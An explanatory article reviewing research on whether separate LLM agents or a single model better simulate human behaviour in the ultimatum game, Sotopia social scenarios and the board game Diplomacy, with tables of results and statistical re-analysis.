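# Single and multi-agent language-model simulations, and testing agents against deceptive opponents in strategy games

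## What is being compared, and in which games?

Researchers use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to simulate people. These models learn from a vast amount of human writing to predict how a passage is likely to continue, so they can continue a description of a person with something such a person might plausibly say or do. Published simulations have covered Supreme Court justices, the inhabitants of an invented town and the subjects of classic economics experiments. Researchers hope that someone drafting a policy could see how simulated people respond to it before it affects real people.

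In a single-model simulation, one model has all the information and writes every character's part. A multi-agent simulation uses a separate agent for each character and gives it only the information that character would have.

An agent here is a language model run in a loop with its own instructions, memory and actions. On its own, a model answers one prompt and stops. The software around an agent sends the model its instructions and a record of events so far, extracts an action (an offer, a message, an order to an army) from the reply, carries it out, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. Two agents can run on the same model and differ only in the text they receive.

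### Three meanings of "multi-agent"

The term "multi-agent system" covers systems with different purposes, and a finding about one kind is weak evidence about the others. The multi-agent simulation uses one agent per simulated person, and its purpose is to reproduce how real people behave. If real people in some situation quarrel and end up with nothing, the simulated people should too, even if that looks foolish.

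A team is several agents that work together on one task or play one side of a game. One agent might write a piece of software while another looks for bugs in it, or several might answer the same question and then debate their answers. What matters is whether the software runs or the answer is right, not whether the team behaves like a group of people. Team members normally benefit from sharing what they know, but doing so would spoil a simulation of two people bargaining.

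Rival agents in a game have separate goals and reasons to hide information from one another. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that lets ordinary language models play the board game Diplomacy against one another. The harness is software that turns the game into prompts for the models and turns their replies into moves. Each model sees the whole board and the orders from earlier turns. It also sees its own goals, its ratings of the other players on a five-step scale from enemy to ally, and its diary, all of which are private to its side. The models write messages, either to everyone or to players they choose, and then submit their moves. Their success is measured by how long they survive and how much of the board they hold, not by how closely they resemble human players.

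The arrangements can be nested. A team might decide the moves of one country in Diplomacy, say, with rival agents running the other six.

### The ultimatum game

The simplest setting for comparing the two kinds of simulation is a bargain between two people. *Simulating Strategic Reasoning* (Sreedhar and Chilton, 2024) uses the ultimatum game, a standard experiment in economics. The proposer has a sum of money and offers part of it to the responder (or receiver). If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed; otherwise, neither gets anything.

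The sum is 1, the offer is *p*, and the smallest offer the responder will accept is *q*. If *p* is at least *q*, the proposer keeps 1 − *p* and the responder receives *p*; otherwise both receive 0.

Suppose both players care only about their own money. Economists solve the game backwards, starting from the last decision. A responder offered one cent must choose between one cent and nothing, and takes the cent. The proposer foresees this, so offers one cent out of a dollar and keeps 99. The responder could threaten beforehand to refuse anything under half, and a proposer who believed the threat would do best to offer half. But the threat is not credible if the responder is self-interested, because carrying it out would mean giving up money.

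People do not play like this. Schank and Miller (2026), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, summarise several meta-analyses and report a mean offer of 41.5% of the money. The most common offer is an even split, and fewer than 4% of offers are for a tenth or less. Responders refuse about 16% of offers overall, but they refuse low offers, which are rare, much more often. Sreedhar and Chilton cite a rejection rate of 90% for offers of 10%. In a brain-imaging experiment, *Lower dorsal striatum activation in association with neuroticism*, participants refused 88.1% of offers of €1 out of €10, 75.8% of €2 offers and 56.7% of €3 offers, and accepted 94.9% of even splits.

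With responders like these, even a selfish proposer can have reason to make a generous offer. A proposer who offers €1 keeps €9 if the responder accepts, but that happens only about one time in eight, so the proposer earns €1.07 on average. Average earnings rise to €1.94 for an offer of €2, €3.03 for €3, and €4.75 for an even split. Of the four splits in that experiment, the even one is best for a purely selfish proposer who expects responders to give up money to punish a low offer. A good simulation therefore has to reproduce both the responder's willingness to lose money and the proposer's anticipation of it.

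The proposer doesn't know *q*. Schank and Miller put the average responder's threshold at 27.1%, well below the average offer, and find the gap puzzling because a proposer could apparently exploit it by offering less. The gap presumably exists partly because thresholds vary a good deal and proposers can't observe them.

### The same bargain, simulated twice

Sreedhar and Chilton had their simulated players play five rounds for a dollar each, so that each side could adjust to the other. They also gave every player a persona, meaning a personality or role assigned in the prompt. Each player was either "greedy" or "fair", which made four pairings possible.

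In the single-model simulation, the model received one prompt naming the two personas, with instructions to create a strategy for the proposer and another for the receiver, then simulate five rounds in which both kept to their strategies. The model replied with one continuous text. In a sample game between two fair players, it first wrote that the proposer would always offer 50 cents and that the receiver would refuse anything less, then simulated five rounds that all ended in even splits.

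The multi-agent simulation had two agents, "Proposer" and "Receiver". Each had directives, an initial plan (to create a strategy), a blank public biography, and a private biography that contained its persona and was hidden from the other agent. The agents could exchange information only by "speaking" to each other.

In the sample game between two fair agents, the proposer saved a strategy to its memory. It would open with 50 cents, drop to 40 if the receiver accepted several offers in a row, and go up by 10 cents after a refusal. The receiver had saved a threshold of 40 cents, which the proposer never learned, and a note to consider 30 in the final round if no acceptable offer had come by then. The proposer offered 50 cents three times and then tried 40. The receiver accepted, and accepted 40 again in the last round.

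This is a small case of information asymmetry, a situation in which some participants know things that others do not. Here is who could see what in the two set-ups:

| | Single-model simulation | Multi-agent simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Both personas | The one model sees both | Each agent sees its own |
| Both strategies | The one model writes and sees both | Each agent writes and sees its own |
| Offers and replies | The one model writes them all | Both agents see them |

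When the single model wrote the first offer, the receiver's rule was already in the text above it, so the proposer could hardly be mistaken about the receiver. A human proposer can be mistaken, and so can a separate agent. Sreedhar and Chilton's separate agents matched human play far more often than the single model did. This was not obvious in advance because, as they point out, a model with the full context of both players might produce a more coherent story.

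The two columns also differ in more than hidden information. Each agent handles one character, while the single model handles two. The agents also call the model repeatedly over the five rounds, while the single-model version completes the game in one reply. Any of these differences could affect the results.

### Diplomacy

In the ultimatum game, an offer is itself the move. Once the receiver accepts an offer of 40 cents, the money is divided and neither player can back out. Researchers have used Diplomacy, a board game that Allan Calhamer designed in the 1950s, to study what happens when players say one thing and do another.

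Seven players each run one of the great powers of Europe before the First World War: Austria-Hungary, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey. The map is divided into provinces, 34 of which are supply centres. According to the rulebook from Renegade Game Studios (2023), every power starts with three centres except Russia, which has four, and the remaining 12 start unowned. A power may have as many units (armies and fleets) as it has centres. The first to control 18 centres wins outright, but the surviving players can also agree to share a draw. After the players draw lots for their countries, the game involves no chance.

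Each game year in Diplomacy has a Spring turn and a Fall turn, and both begin with negotiation. Players may talk privately in small groups, spread rumours and sign documents, but nothing they say or sign is binding. Each player then secretly writes an order for every unit, and all players reveal their orders simultaneously. The rulebook treats deceit as ordinary play. One of its diagrams, which explains how a unit that stays in place can block others, shows a Russian player who tells Germany that his army will leave Prussia but then orders it to stay, so two German units behind it cannot move.

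This is full-press Diplomacy, in which players negotiate freely. A simpler version, "no-press", removes the messages. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game*, observe that the two are otherwise exactly the same game, because players may choose any legal move regardless of what they said. Talk matters only if it changes what somebody orders, and the range of possible orders is large. The paper puts the number of legal combinations of orders at between 10^21 and 10^64 per turn, compared with fewer than 100 legal moves in chess.

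Players talk because of the support order. All units are equally strong and only one can occupy a province, so a lone attacker cannot push out a lone defender. But a unit can give up its own move to support another unit, including another player's, if it could itself have moved into the disputed province. An attacker with one supporter can then push out a lone defender.

An attack on a supporting unit can also cut its support. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) gives the example of a French army moving from Paris into Burgundy, with support from Marseilles, against a German army that wants the same province. If Italy attacks Marseilles from Piedmont, the two sides are equal again and neither army gets in. France therefore needs Italy not to attack, which is something else players bargain over.

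### A promise of support

In this example, it is a Fall turn, after which each power takes control of any centre its units occupy. Germany has an army in Belgium, a centre it already owns. France wants Belgium and has an army next door in Burgundy. England has a fleet in the English Channel, which borders both Belgium and Brest, a French centre that France has left empty. No other unit is close enough to interfere.

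If France attacks alone, it is one unit against one and neither moves. So the French player asks England for support, and England agrees. France orders its army from Burgundy to Belgium. Whether the attack succeeds depends on the order England has written down for its fleet.

| England's order | Attack on Belgium | England | France | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support the French attack (promise kept) | Succeeds, 2 against 1 | no change | +1 centre | −1 centre |
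| Move to Brest (promise broken) | Fails, 1 against 1 | +1 centre | −1 centre | no change |

If England breaks its promise, it gains a centre and the right to another unit this turn, whereas keeping it gains only France's goodwill. France ends up two centres worse off if the promise is broken, and losing Brest hurts more than losing most centres because it is one of only three places where France can build new units. France was exposed because it trusted England enough to leave Brest without a unit.

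Breaking its promise may hurt England later, since it will need another player's help before it reaches 18 centres. How much it hurts depends partly on who knows about the broken promise. All seven players see the English fleet move into Brest, but only England and France know for certain that England had promised to do something else. France can tell the others, who must then decide whether to believe it. If Brest is England's eighteenth centre, the game ends before anyone can retaliate.

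The broken promise also doesn't prove that England lied. The English player may have meant it at the time and then noticed that Brest was empty, and the written orders would be the same in either case.

An agent in the ultimatum game cannot see its partner's limits. An agent in Diplomacy has the same problem, and its partners may also be trying to deceive it. Comparing the two games raises the questions of when separate agents do better than a single model that writes every player's part, and how separate agents fare when some of them deceive the others.

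## Did separate agents reproduce human bargaining better than one model?

By Sreedhar and Chilton's own measure, separate agents reproduced human bargaining much better than a single model. With GPT-4, they judged 35 of 40 multi-agent runs human-like (87.5%), against 20 of 40 single-model runs (50%). With the older GPT-3.5, the counts were 33 and 17 (82.5% and 42.5%). However, most of the failures came from strategies the models wrote before play began, and some of the rules for judging those strategies were a poor match for how people behave.

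Sreedhar and Chilton ran 160 five-round games, ten for each of the four pairings of greedy and fair players with each model and each structure. They set the models' temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, to 0.5, so the same prompt could produce different games.

The single prompt was two sentences long, and only the words "greedy" and "fair" changed between pairings. Neither this prompt nor the agents' instructions explained the rules of the game or defined the personas. In *Simulating Human Strategic Behavior* (2024), a fuller account of the same experiment, Sreedhar and Chilton report that the models could infer the rest from the game's name.

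The agents ran on an adapted version of the software behind Smallville, an invented town with 25 inhabitants. Park, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) built the town for *Generative Agents* and ran it for two simulated days to see whether language models could behave believably. Each agent has a written log of everything it observes. Before the agent acts, the software scores the log entries by how recent, important and relevant they are, and puts the highest-scoring ones into the prompt. The agent also makes plans. Two or three times a day, the software asks the model to draw general conclusions from recent entries and adds them to the log.

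Sreedhar and Chilton put both players in a single location called "Default" because the ultimatum game doesn't need a town. Agents in Smallville can speak at any time, so to make them take turns, they used directives to instruct the proposer to wait for an answer before making another offer, and the receiver to speak only in reply to an offer.

### How they judged a run

Sreedhar and Chilton based their scoring on published studies of human players. In the first round, each player had to act within these limits:

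| Player | What passes in round one |
|---|---|
| Fair proposer | Offers 40 to 60 cents |
| Greedy proposer | Offers less than 50 cents |
| Fair receiver | Accepts 40 cents or more, refuses anything less |
| Greedy receiver | Accepts only offers above 50 cents |

From the second round on, the researchers expected a proposer to offer about the same amount after an acceptance and slightly more after a refusal. They expected a receiver to keep its threshold at first. If no offer had succeeded, they expected it to lower the threshold and perhaps drop it altogether in the fifth round, when a refusal could no longer influence later offers.

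The evaluation also covered the written strategies. A complete strategy covers every situation the game can reach. The proposer needs an opening offer and a plan for what to do after an acceptance and after a refusal. The receiver needs an answer to any offer from $0 to $1 in every round, which a threshold usually provides. The strategy also had to suit the persona, and the player had to follow it.

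One greedy proposer planned to open at 10 cents, add perhaps 5 cents after each refusal, and stop once it would rather get nothing than give away more. Sreedhar and Chilton classed this strategy as incomplete because it did not cover what to do if the receiver accepted. One greedy receiver planned to refuse anything under 40 cents, lower that minimum if offers stayed low, and take almost anything in the last round. They classed this strategy as inconsistent with the persona because a greedy receiver should hold out for more than half.

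### Where the gap comes from

The table gives the number of human-like runs out of ten for each pairing, with the proposer's persona first.

| Pairing | GPT-4, agents | GPT-4, single model | GPT-3.5, agents | GPT-3.5, single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair–fair | 10 | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| Fair–greedy | 8 | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| Greedy–fair | 9 | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Greedy–greedy | 8 | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| Total out of 40 | 35 | 20 | 33 | 17 |

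(In their text, Sreedhar and Chilton put the GPT-3.5 agents at 80%, but the four pairings add up to 33 of 40, or 82.5%.)

They tested the GPT-4 totals with a chi-square test, which compares the counts with what one would expect if the structure made no difference. In that case the 55 human-like runs would divide evenly, 27.5 to each structure, and so would the 25 failures, 12.5 to each. All four actual counts differ from these by 7.5. Squaring each difference, dividing it by the expected count and adding up gives

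χ² = 2 × (7.5² / 27.5) + 2 × (7.5² / 12.5) = 4.09 + 9.00 = 13.09.

Chance alone would produce a value that large about three times in 10,000. The same calculation for GPT-3.5 gives 13.65, so the overall difference is unlikely to be due to chance with either model.

With GPT-4, the whole gap comes from each structure's 30 runs with at least one greedy player, of which the agents passed 25 and the single model 10. Both structures scored ten out of ten with pairs of fair players. Pairs of greedy players account for seven of the 15 runs separating the structures, as the agents passed eight and the single model one. If the structures were equally likely to pass, the probability of a split at least that uneven would be about 0.005 by Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples. The probabilities for the two mixed pairings, taken separately, are 0.17 and 0.14, so neither result would be convincing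 alone.

The GPT-3.5 results don't fit the explanation that a single model has trouble writing greedy characters. With GPT-3.5, the single model did best with two greedy players, trailing the agents by only one run, and the largest gap was for two fair players. Moving to GPT-4 raised the single model's fair–fair score from three to ten and lowered its greedy–greedy score from six to one. Each score also comes from ten runs of one prompt wording, so it measures how reliably that wording works with that model. A different wording might have done better or worse.

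### What went wrong in the failed runs

The single model usually failed by writing an incomplete strategy for the proposer or giving the receiver a threshold that didn't suit its persona. With GPT-4, the single model wrote 19 incomplete proposer strategies out of 40 and 16 receiver strategies that were out of character, compared with 2 and 5 for the separate agents. With GPT-3.5, the single model wrote 13 incomplete proposer strategies and the agents wrote 3, but the difference in out-of-character receiver strategies was smaller, at 8 and 6.

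Gameplay mistakes were rarer, and the separate agents made none in 80 runs. Sreedhar and Chilton write in their introduction that a player departed from its strategy in only one of 40 single-model runs, but their table of errors lists gameplay mistakes in five runs with GPT-4 and nine with GPT-3.5.

The researchers had expected the reverse. They thought the single model would write the strategies easily but might lose track of them, or of earlier rounds, as its text grew longer. They think it wrote neither strategy thoroughly because it had to write two at once. This is plausible, and it may also explain why GPT-4 had no trouble with two fair players. A fair proposer's plan can be one line, to offer 50 cents every time whether the receiver accepts or refuses, while a greedy proposer who wants to find out how little the receiver will take needs a plan for how to respond to each answer.

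Across all four conditions, 52 of the 160 runs had at least one faulty strategy, and 49 of those failed, compared with 6 of the other 108. The headline percentages therefore mostly measure whether the model wrote a thorough plan in keeping with its persona.

### Do people meet these standards?

The rule for greedy receivers is the most doubtful. If being greedy means caring mainly about money, a greedy person has little reason to refuse half of a dollar. Hu and Mai (2021), in *Social value orientation modulates fairness processing during social decision-making*, used a questionnaire about dividing money to sort 59 people into "proself" (more selfish) and "prosocial" groups, then showed each person 300 offers of a share of 10 yuan. The proself group accepted 96% of offers of 4 or 5 yuan, almost the same as the prosocial group (95%). When the offer was only 1 or 2 yuan, the proself group accepted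 51%, compared with 17% for the prosocial group.

Hu and Mai's participants believed that each offer came from a different person, who would never learn their answer. In a five-round game with one partner, a greedy receiver could reasonably refuse an even split in the hope of getting more next time, but the rule that greedy receivers do this needs evidence from people playing that game. Sreedhar and Chilton say that greedy receivers in human experiments typically refuse near-even offers, and cite two reviews for their ranges. Yet they summarise one of these reviews, by Houser and McCabe, as finding that receivers almost always accept offers of 40% or 50%.

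The proposer rules have better support but don't distinguish well between greedy and fair offers. In *Dispositional greed*, Seuntjens, Zeelenberg and colleagues (2015) measured greed with a seven-item scale and found, among 603 participants, that greedier people kept more for themselves in ultimatum games. An offer below half is therefore a reasonable sign of greed, but an offer of 40 to 49 cents counts as both greedy and fair. The average human offer, about 40% of the money, falls in that range. This may partly explain why no proposer strategy in the experiment failed for being out of character.

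The gap does not depend entirely on the greedy-receiver rule. Suppose one stops judging strategies by persona at all. With GPT-4, the single model would still have an incomplete strategy in 18 of 40 runs, and the agents in 2. (The tables of results disagree by one run on the single model's figure, which is why 19 appeared above.)

Completeness is not evidence that a strategy resembles people's, though it is a sensible thing to want. Sreedhar and Chilton took only offers and replies from the human studies, so they had no figures on how often people's plans are complete. A person who planned to open at 10 cents and go up after each refusal would presumably know what to do if the receiver took the 10 cents, even if the plan didn't mention it.

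Excluding both tests of the strategies leaves only the mistakes in play. The single model made five using GPT-4 and nine using GPT-3.5, while the separate agents made none with either. Fisher's exact test gives p-values of about 0.05 for GPT-4 and 0.002 for GPT-3.5. The separate agents still do better, but by much less than 87.5% to 50%.

Even a perfect score would not show that a simulation resembles a population. The rules apply to each run separately, so ten fair–fair runs that all consisted of five even splits would score 100%. Real people vary in what they offer and in the lowest offer they will accept. A policymaker could not learn from the score how many people would reject a given offer.

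### What else the agents had

The agents differed from the single model in having hidden personas and only one strategy each to write, but also in having memory, planning and many more calls to the model.

Sreedhar, Cai and colleagues (2025) built the agents in their follow-up study, *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs*, on GPTeam, an open-source imitation of Smallville. The 2024 agents took the same kinds of input, including a stop condition for the initial plan. In *GPTeam*, the developers itstimconnors, alecvxyz and colleagues (2023) describe a loop that each agent repeats. The software prompts the model to rate the importance of each new memory, make plans if there are none, decide whether to continue with the current plan, and then act. It also periodically prompts the model to pose three questions about recent events and answer them.

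If the 2024 agents made only three calls per turn, two players would have used 30 calls over five rounds, while the single model used one.

Park and colleagues showed that additions such as memory and planning can make a simulated person more believable without changing the number of agents or who knows what. They interviewed the inhabitants of Smallville and had 100 people rank the answers by believability. They then converted the rankings into ratings, with higher numbers for versions that tended to rank above the others. The full version scored 29.89. Removing the general conclusions lowered the score to 26.88, removing plans as well lowered it to 25.64, and removing all access to the log lowered it to 21.21, slightly below the 22.95 for answers that hired workers wrote in character. However, believability isn't the same as accuracy, and a five-round game requires little memory.

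The agents and the single model also arrived at their strategies differently. In the logs, the agents consider several possible strategies, then choose or combine them, before saving one to memory. In the single model's sample game, the strategies follow almost immediately after the prompt. Sreedhar and Chilton cite research in which asking a model to write out intermediate steps raised its score on school mathematics problems from 18% to 57%. Some of the agents' advantage could have the same cause, but only a comparison at a matched budget could settle this.

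Sreedhar and Chilton argue that better prompting is unlikely to close the gap, because they kept the wording as similar as possible in the single-model and multi-agent setups. But this applies only to the text they wrote themselves. Software like GPTeam adds its own instructions. For example, GPTeam's standard prompt tells each agent that it is a character in front of a live audience.

The researchers tried a few changes to the prompts. They told the model to plan for both acceptance and refusal, defined the two personas, and asked for strategies without any play. The same kinds of error persisted, even without any play, so the length of the game was not to blame. But the researchers describe these trials only briefly and give no counts, and they don't describe trying the most obvious change, asking for the two strategies in separate prompts.

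### A game the models already knew

The models identified the ultimatum game from its name, so it was clearly in their training data, and they might have been recreating games or advice from that data. Sreedhar and Chilton acknowledge this but think it is unlikely to be a concern, because if the models were only repeating examples, the single model should have excelled, but it did poorly.

This reply is weak because both structures used the same models, with the same training, so the single model's low score doesn't rule out recall in the separate agents. Recalling how a greedy proposer behaves may be an easier task than recalling two roles and combining them. The single model's failures also don't suggest that it lacked information about the game. GPT-4 produced ten acceptable games out of ten for two fair players, and in other cases it mostly failed by leaving out part of a plan.

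The single model and the separate agents could both draw on familiarity with the game, so recall alone cannot explain why one did better. But recall does make it hard to predict whether agents would behave like people in a situation nobody has written about, which is the use Sreedhar and Chilton have in mind.

In the follow-up, Sreedhar and colleagues concede that the ultimatum game probably appears often in training data, and they turn to the public goods game. Each player receives some money and decides how much to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiply the pot by 1.6 and divide it equally among the players. With four players, someone who contributes a dollar gets only 40 cents of it back, so each player earns the most by contributing nothing, although all would gain if everyone contributed.

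The first tests repeated known experiments with agents running on GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model. The agents responded in the same direction as people, but often too strongly. People contribute about 6% more when others can see what they give, whereas the agents' average contribution rose from about 35% of their money to 60%.

To test whether the agents were only repeating published results, Sreedhar and colleagues borrowed a manipulation from another game that, to their knowledge, nobody had tried on people in the public goods game. Agents that had "read" phrases such as "we are family" contributed about 65% of their money, while those that had "read" phrases such as "I want to profit" contributed about 30%. The difference was in the direction that the other game would suggest.

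That is some evidence, though not strong, that the agents were not simply repeating a known result. The phrases are almost instructions to the agent, and there is no human figure for this combination to compare the size of the effect with. These experiments also used only separate agents, so they don't show whether a single model would have done just as well.

### Separating hidden information from divided work

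Two explanations for the agents' lead are especially hard to tell apart. Each agent lacked information about the other player, as a person would. Each agent also had only one strategy to write. The original experiment changed both together, but a small extension could change them one at a time:

| Condition | Who writes the strategies | What the writer can see |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | One prompt for both | Both personas and both strategies |
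| Divided, open | One prompt for each player | Both personas, and any strategy already written |
| Divided, hidden | One prompt for each player | That player's persona only |

All three conditions would use the same model, without long-term memory or repeated planning, and the same limit on text length. A difference between the first two conditions would show the effect of writing one strategy per prompt. Any further difference between the second and third would come from hiding information. The researchers could then have each pair of strategies played out twice, once by a single model that writes all five rounds and once by two agents, to see whether the structure also affects mistakes in play. They would need results from people who had played the same five rounds for comparison, ideally with a measure of how selfish each person was.

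The existing results suggest that separate agents did better because the work was divided between them, rather than because information was hidden from each one. Sreedhar and Chilton were surprised to find that the single model did not seem to misuse its knowledge of both players or confuse what each should know. Its main faults, unfinished plans and unsuitable thresholds, also do not suggest that it exploited this knowledge. A proposer that did so would go straight to the lowest offer that the receiver was going to accept.

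Seeing the other player's persona may have affected the single model's results, but the evidence is weak. With GPT-4, at least 17 of its 20 failures involved an incomplete proposer strategy, but only 14 had a greedy proposer, so at least three of the incomplete strategies belonged to fair proposers. Those proposers must have had greedy partners, because no run failed when both players were fair. Perhaps the model wrote a more complicated plan for the fair proposer when it could see that the receiver was greedy, and then didn't finish it. A separate agent could not have adjusted its first plan in this way. With ten runs per pairing, the pattern could easily be chance.

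Hidden information also has little chance to affect the ultimatum game. The proposer doesn't know the receiver's persona or threshold, but nothing else is hidden, and every refusal reveals something about them. Sreedhar and Chilton expect that a single model might have more trouble keeping each character's knowledge separate in a game with more players. In social role-play, where characters have more to hide from each other, comparing the two structures has produced the opposite result.

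## Do other simulation studies agree?

Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Is this the real life?*, compared the same two structures in everyday social situations and found that the single model did better. With GPT-3.5, which Sreedhar and Chilton also used, its characters scored 8.44 out of 10 for reaching their goals, against 6.95 for separate agents. Human raters also thought its dialogues sounded more natural. However, the goal score does not measure how much the characters behaved like people, and the single model succeeded partly by using information that its characters did not have.

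The situations came from Sotopia, a platform with 90 written scenarios and 40 characters, who have occupations, personalities and secrets. Both characters in a scenario know the setting, and each has a private goal. In one example, one character is selling an antique chair for $100 and the other wants to buy it for $80.

Zhou and colleagues ran every scenario in three modes:

- **Script:** one model sees everything and writes the whole conversation at once, as a narrator. This is a single-model simulation.
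- **Agents:** two agents take turns, and each sees only what its own character would know. This is a multi-agent simulation.
- **Mindreaders:** two agents take turns, but each can also see the other character's goal and secrets.

The comparison between Agents and Mindreaders shows the effect of hiding information. Sreedhar and Chilton's experiment could not separate this effect from the effect of dividing the work.

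Each scenario had five pairs of characters, which gave 450 simulations for each model in each mode. The models were GPT-3.5 and Mixtral-8x7B, which anyone can download. GPT-4 was the judge model (a language model that scores what other models did) and rated how fully the characters achieved their goals.

| Average goal score (0 to 10) | GPT-3.5 | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 6.95 | 7.49 |
| Mindreaders | 7.45 | 8.30 |
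| Script | 8.44 | 8.40 |

Letting the agents see each other's secrets closed 0.81 of the 0.91-point gap between Agents and Script with Mixtral, but only 0.50 of the 1.49-point gap with GPT-3.5. So hidden information explains nearly all of the gap for Mixtral and about a third of it for GPT-3.5. The rest presumably comes from having one narrator write both parts in one go.

### Finding a friend and haggling over a price

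The effect of hidden information also depended on the task. In one group of scenarios, two strangers at a party try to find out whether they have a friend in common. Each has a list of friends that gives their hobbies and employers. Script and Mindreaders scored about the same on this task, and both did significantly better than Agents.

A sample script shows why. Donovan makes small talk and then asks Benjamin whether he knows Jacob, the only person on both lists. Donovan has five friends, so he would name Jacob first only one time in five if he guessed at random. Zhou and colleagues measured how far into each conversation the shared friend's name first came up, with 0 for the start and 1 for the end. The average was 0.13 in Script and 0.39 in Agents.

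In haggling, however, Mindreaders scored significantly lower than Script, so knowing the other side's target price was not enough to match Script's scores. The scripts ended in a sale 94% of the time, compared with 30% for separate agents, which tended to walk away when a deal looked unlikely. A single model can make both characters compromise, whereas each separate agent has instructions to pursue its own character's goal.

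The prompts may account for part of this difference. The agents' prompt listed acceptable reasons for leaving a conversation, including boredom and lost patience, while the Script prompt only listed leaving among the actions a character could take. The experiment also had no human pairs, so it cannot show whether 94% or 30% is closer to what people would do.

### Training agents on the scripts

If scripts are more successful, agents might be able to learn from them. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write scripts for 269 new scenarios, which yielded 1,252 usable conversations. They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 (trained it further) on these conversations to produce a character's next turn from what that character would know.

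The fine-tuned agents averaged 7.93, up from 6.95 but below the 8.44 for scripts. They also became less long-winded, at about 15 words per turn, and raters no longer significantly preferred the scripts (p = 0.07). With only 30 ratings for each comparison, though, the test could have missed a moderate preference.

Friend-finding barely improved. The fine-tuned agents had learned to ask about a particular name early on, but they had no way of knowing which name to choose. In a sample conversation, Donovan asks Benjamin about Chris and then Demetrius, but Benjamin knows neither of them.

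Goal scores for haggling rose a good deal, but the share of conversations that ended in a sale also rose, from 30% to 93%. Zhou and colleagues think the agents had learned to be agreeable rather than to negotiate. Such an agent would be a poor choice to bargain on someone's behalf.

### Why the two studies can both be right

Sreedhar and Chilton tested whether players' strategies, offers and replies fell within limits based on human play. Zhou and colleagues tested whether characters got what they wanted. A simulation can do better on the second test by behaving less like real people, whose goals often conflict. In one scenario, Naomi has been driving for five hours and wants Lena to take over, but Lena wants to rest. Normally at least one of them would be disappointed, so a simulation in which both usually succeed may be unrealistic.

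A high goal score is therefore evidence that a method produces successful conversations, but not that real conversations would go the same way. Simulated players can also score high for human-likeness without succeeding. For example, two greedy players who reject each other's terms and both get nothing could pass Sreedhar and Chilton's test, but they would be poor negotiators.

The naturalness ratings are harder to reconcile with the ultimatum-game result, because they do measure likeness to people. Nine graduate students compared pairs of dialogues and chose the one that sounded more like two people in that situation. They clearly preferred the scripts to the conversations between separate agents. However, their choices probably depended largely on wording, since the agents' turns were long and repetitive. Sreedhar and Chilton ignored wording and scored amounts of money. An agent can make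 the offers a person would make even if it sounds stilted. A script can also read fluently when a character does something implausible, such as guessing the name of a stranger's friend.

The tasks also tested different abilities. The single model in the ultimatum game failed mostly at writing strategies, which Zhou and colleagues never asked their single model to do.

Anyone predicting what people will do should give more weight to a simulation's decisions than to its prose, and should be wary of giving one model all the information when the characters have secrets that matter. If the characters don't have to interact, a single model may be enough. Sreedhar and colleagues cite research in which one model simulated the results of 70 social-science experiments. Its results correlated with the human results at 0.85 for published experiments and 0.90 for unpublished ones, which could not have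 been in its training data.

It is not always clear which structure a study used. Zhou and colleagues had to read the code for Smallville, the simulated town, to learn how its inhabitants talked to each other, and found that an early version had generated conversations much as their Script mode does. They recommend that researchers publish a "simulation card" that states, among other things, what each agent could see.

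### How newer models divide money

Later experiments with economic games mostly test something more basic, which is whether a model playing one part behaves as a person would. The results differ greatly between models. Most of these experiments don't include a single model that writes every part.

Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, tested ten models as proposers, who divide money with another player. The other player can refuse the offer in the ultimatum game but not in the dictator game. Human proposers typically give more in the ultimatum game. A proposer who does this is presumably trying to avoid a refusal, so comparing the two games tests whether a model anticipates the other player's reaction.

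The researchers took their instructions from a 2011 experiment in villages in northeast India. The sums in that experiment ranged from 20 to 20,000 rupees, or about 1.6 to 1,600 hours of local wages. The researchers added a 200,000-rupee sum and asked each model 150 times in each condition.

| | Average ultimatum offer | Offered more than in the dictator game? |
|---|---|---|
| People (2011 experiment) | 19% | not tested |
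| GPT-5.1 | 45% | yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% | yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37% | no |
| GPT-4o | 34% | no |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28% | yes |
| GPT-4 | 23% | no |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 20% | yes |
| Kimi K1.5 | 6% | no |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | yes |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | no |

People's average offer was less than half the usual figure of about 40% because the instructions encouraged low offers. They explained that a responder who wants money should accept any positive amount, and that a proposer facing such a responder should offer as little as possible. GPT-5.1's average offer of 45% is close to what people offer in most ultimatum experiments, but people who read these instructions offered far less.

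Claude Opus 4.1 came closest to the human average, but the villagers offered a smaller share as the sum grew, while Opus's share rose and fell. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only model whose share declined steadily, and it offered almost nothing even at the smallest sum.

Reminding the models to respond as if they were human did not reliably help either. Every prompt began with this instruction, and repeating it near the end raised the offers of seven of the ten models, including some that were already more generous than the villagers.

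Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, tested six models without personas. They varied the sum from $10 to $10,000, whether the responder was a person or another AI, and whether the model was playing for itself or advising a person. Five of the models were open and ran on a laptop, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest systems. Average offers ranged from 7.5% for GPT-5 mini to 67.9% for Llama 3.2, the smallest model.

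The larger Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, offered 44% overall, close to the human figure, but this average is misleading because its offers varied widely between conditions. With $10 at stake and an AI responder, Araujo and Uhlig estimate that it offered about 92% when playing for itself and 20% when advising a person. Other models' offers depended strongly on whether the responder was human. DeepSeek offered about 27 percentage points more when it was, and Gemma offered about 24 points less.

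The models often justified very generous offers as a way to avoid refusal, and in a revised abstract Araujo and Uhlig conclude that the offers reflect this risk, though they look altruistic. The risk of refusal is a good reason to offer half, but offering more can do little to raise the chance of acceptance because people already accept nearly all even splits. Mistral, another of the six models, suggested keeping $1 out of $10.

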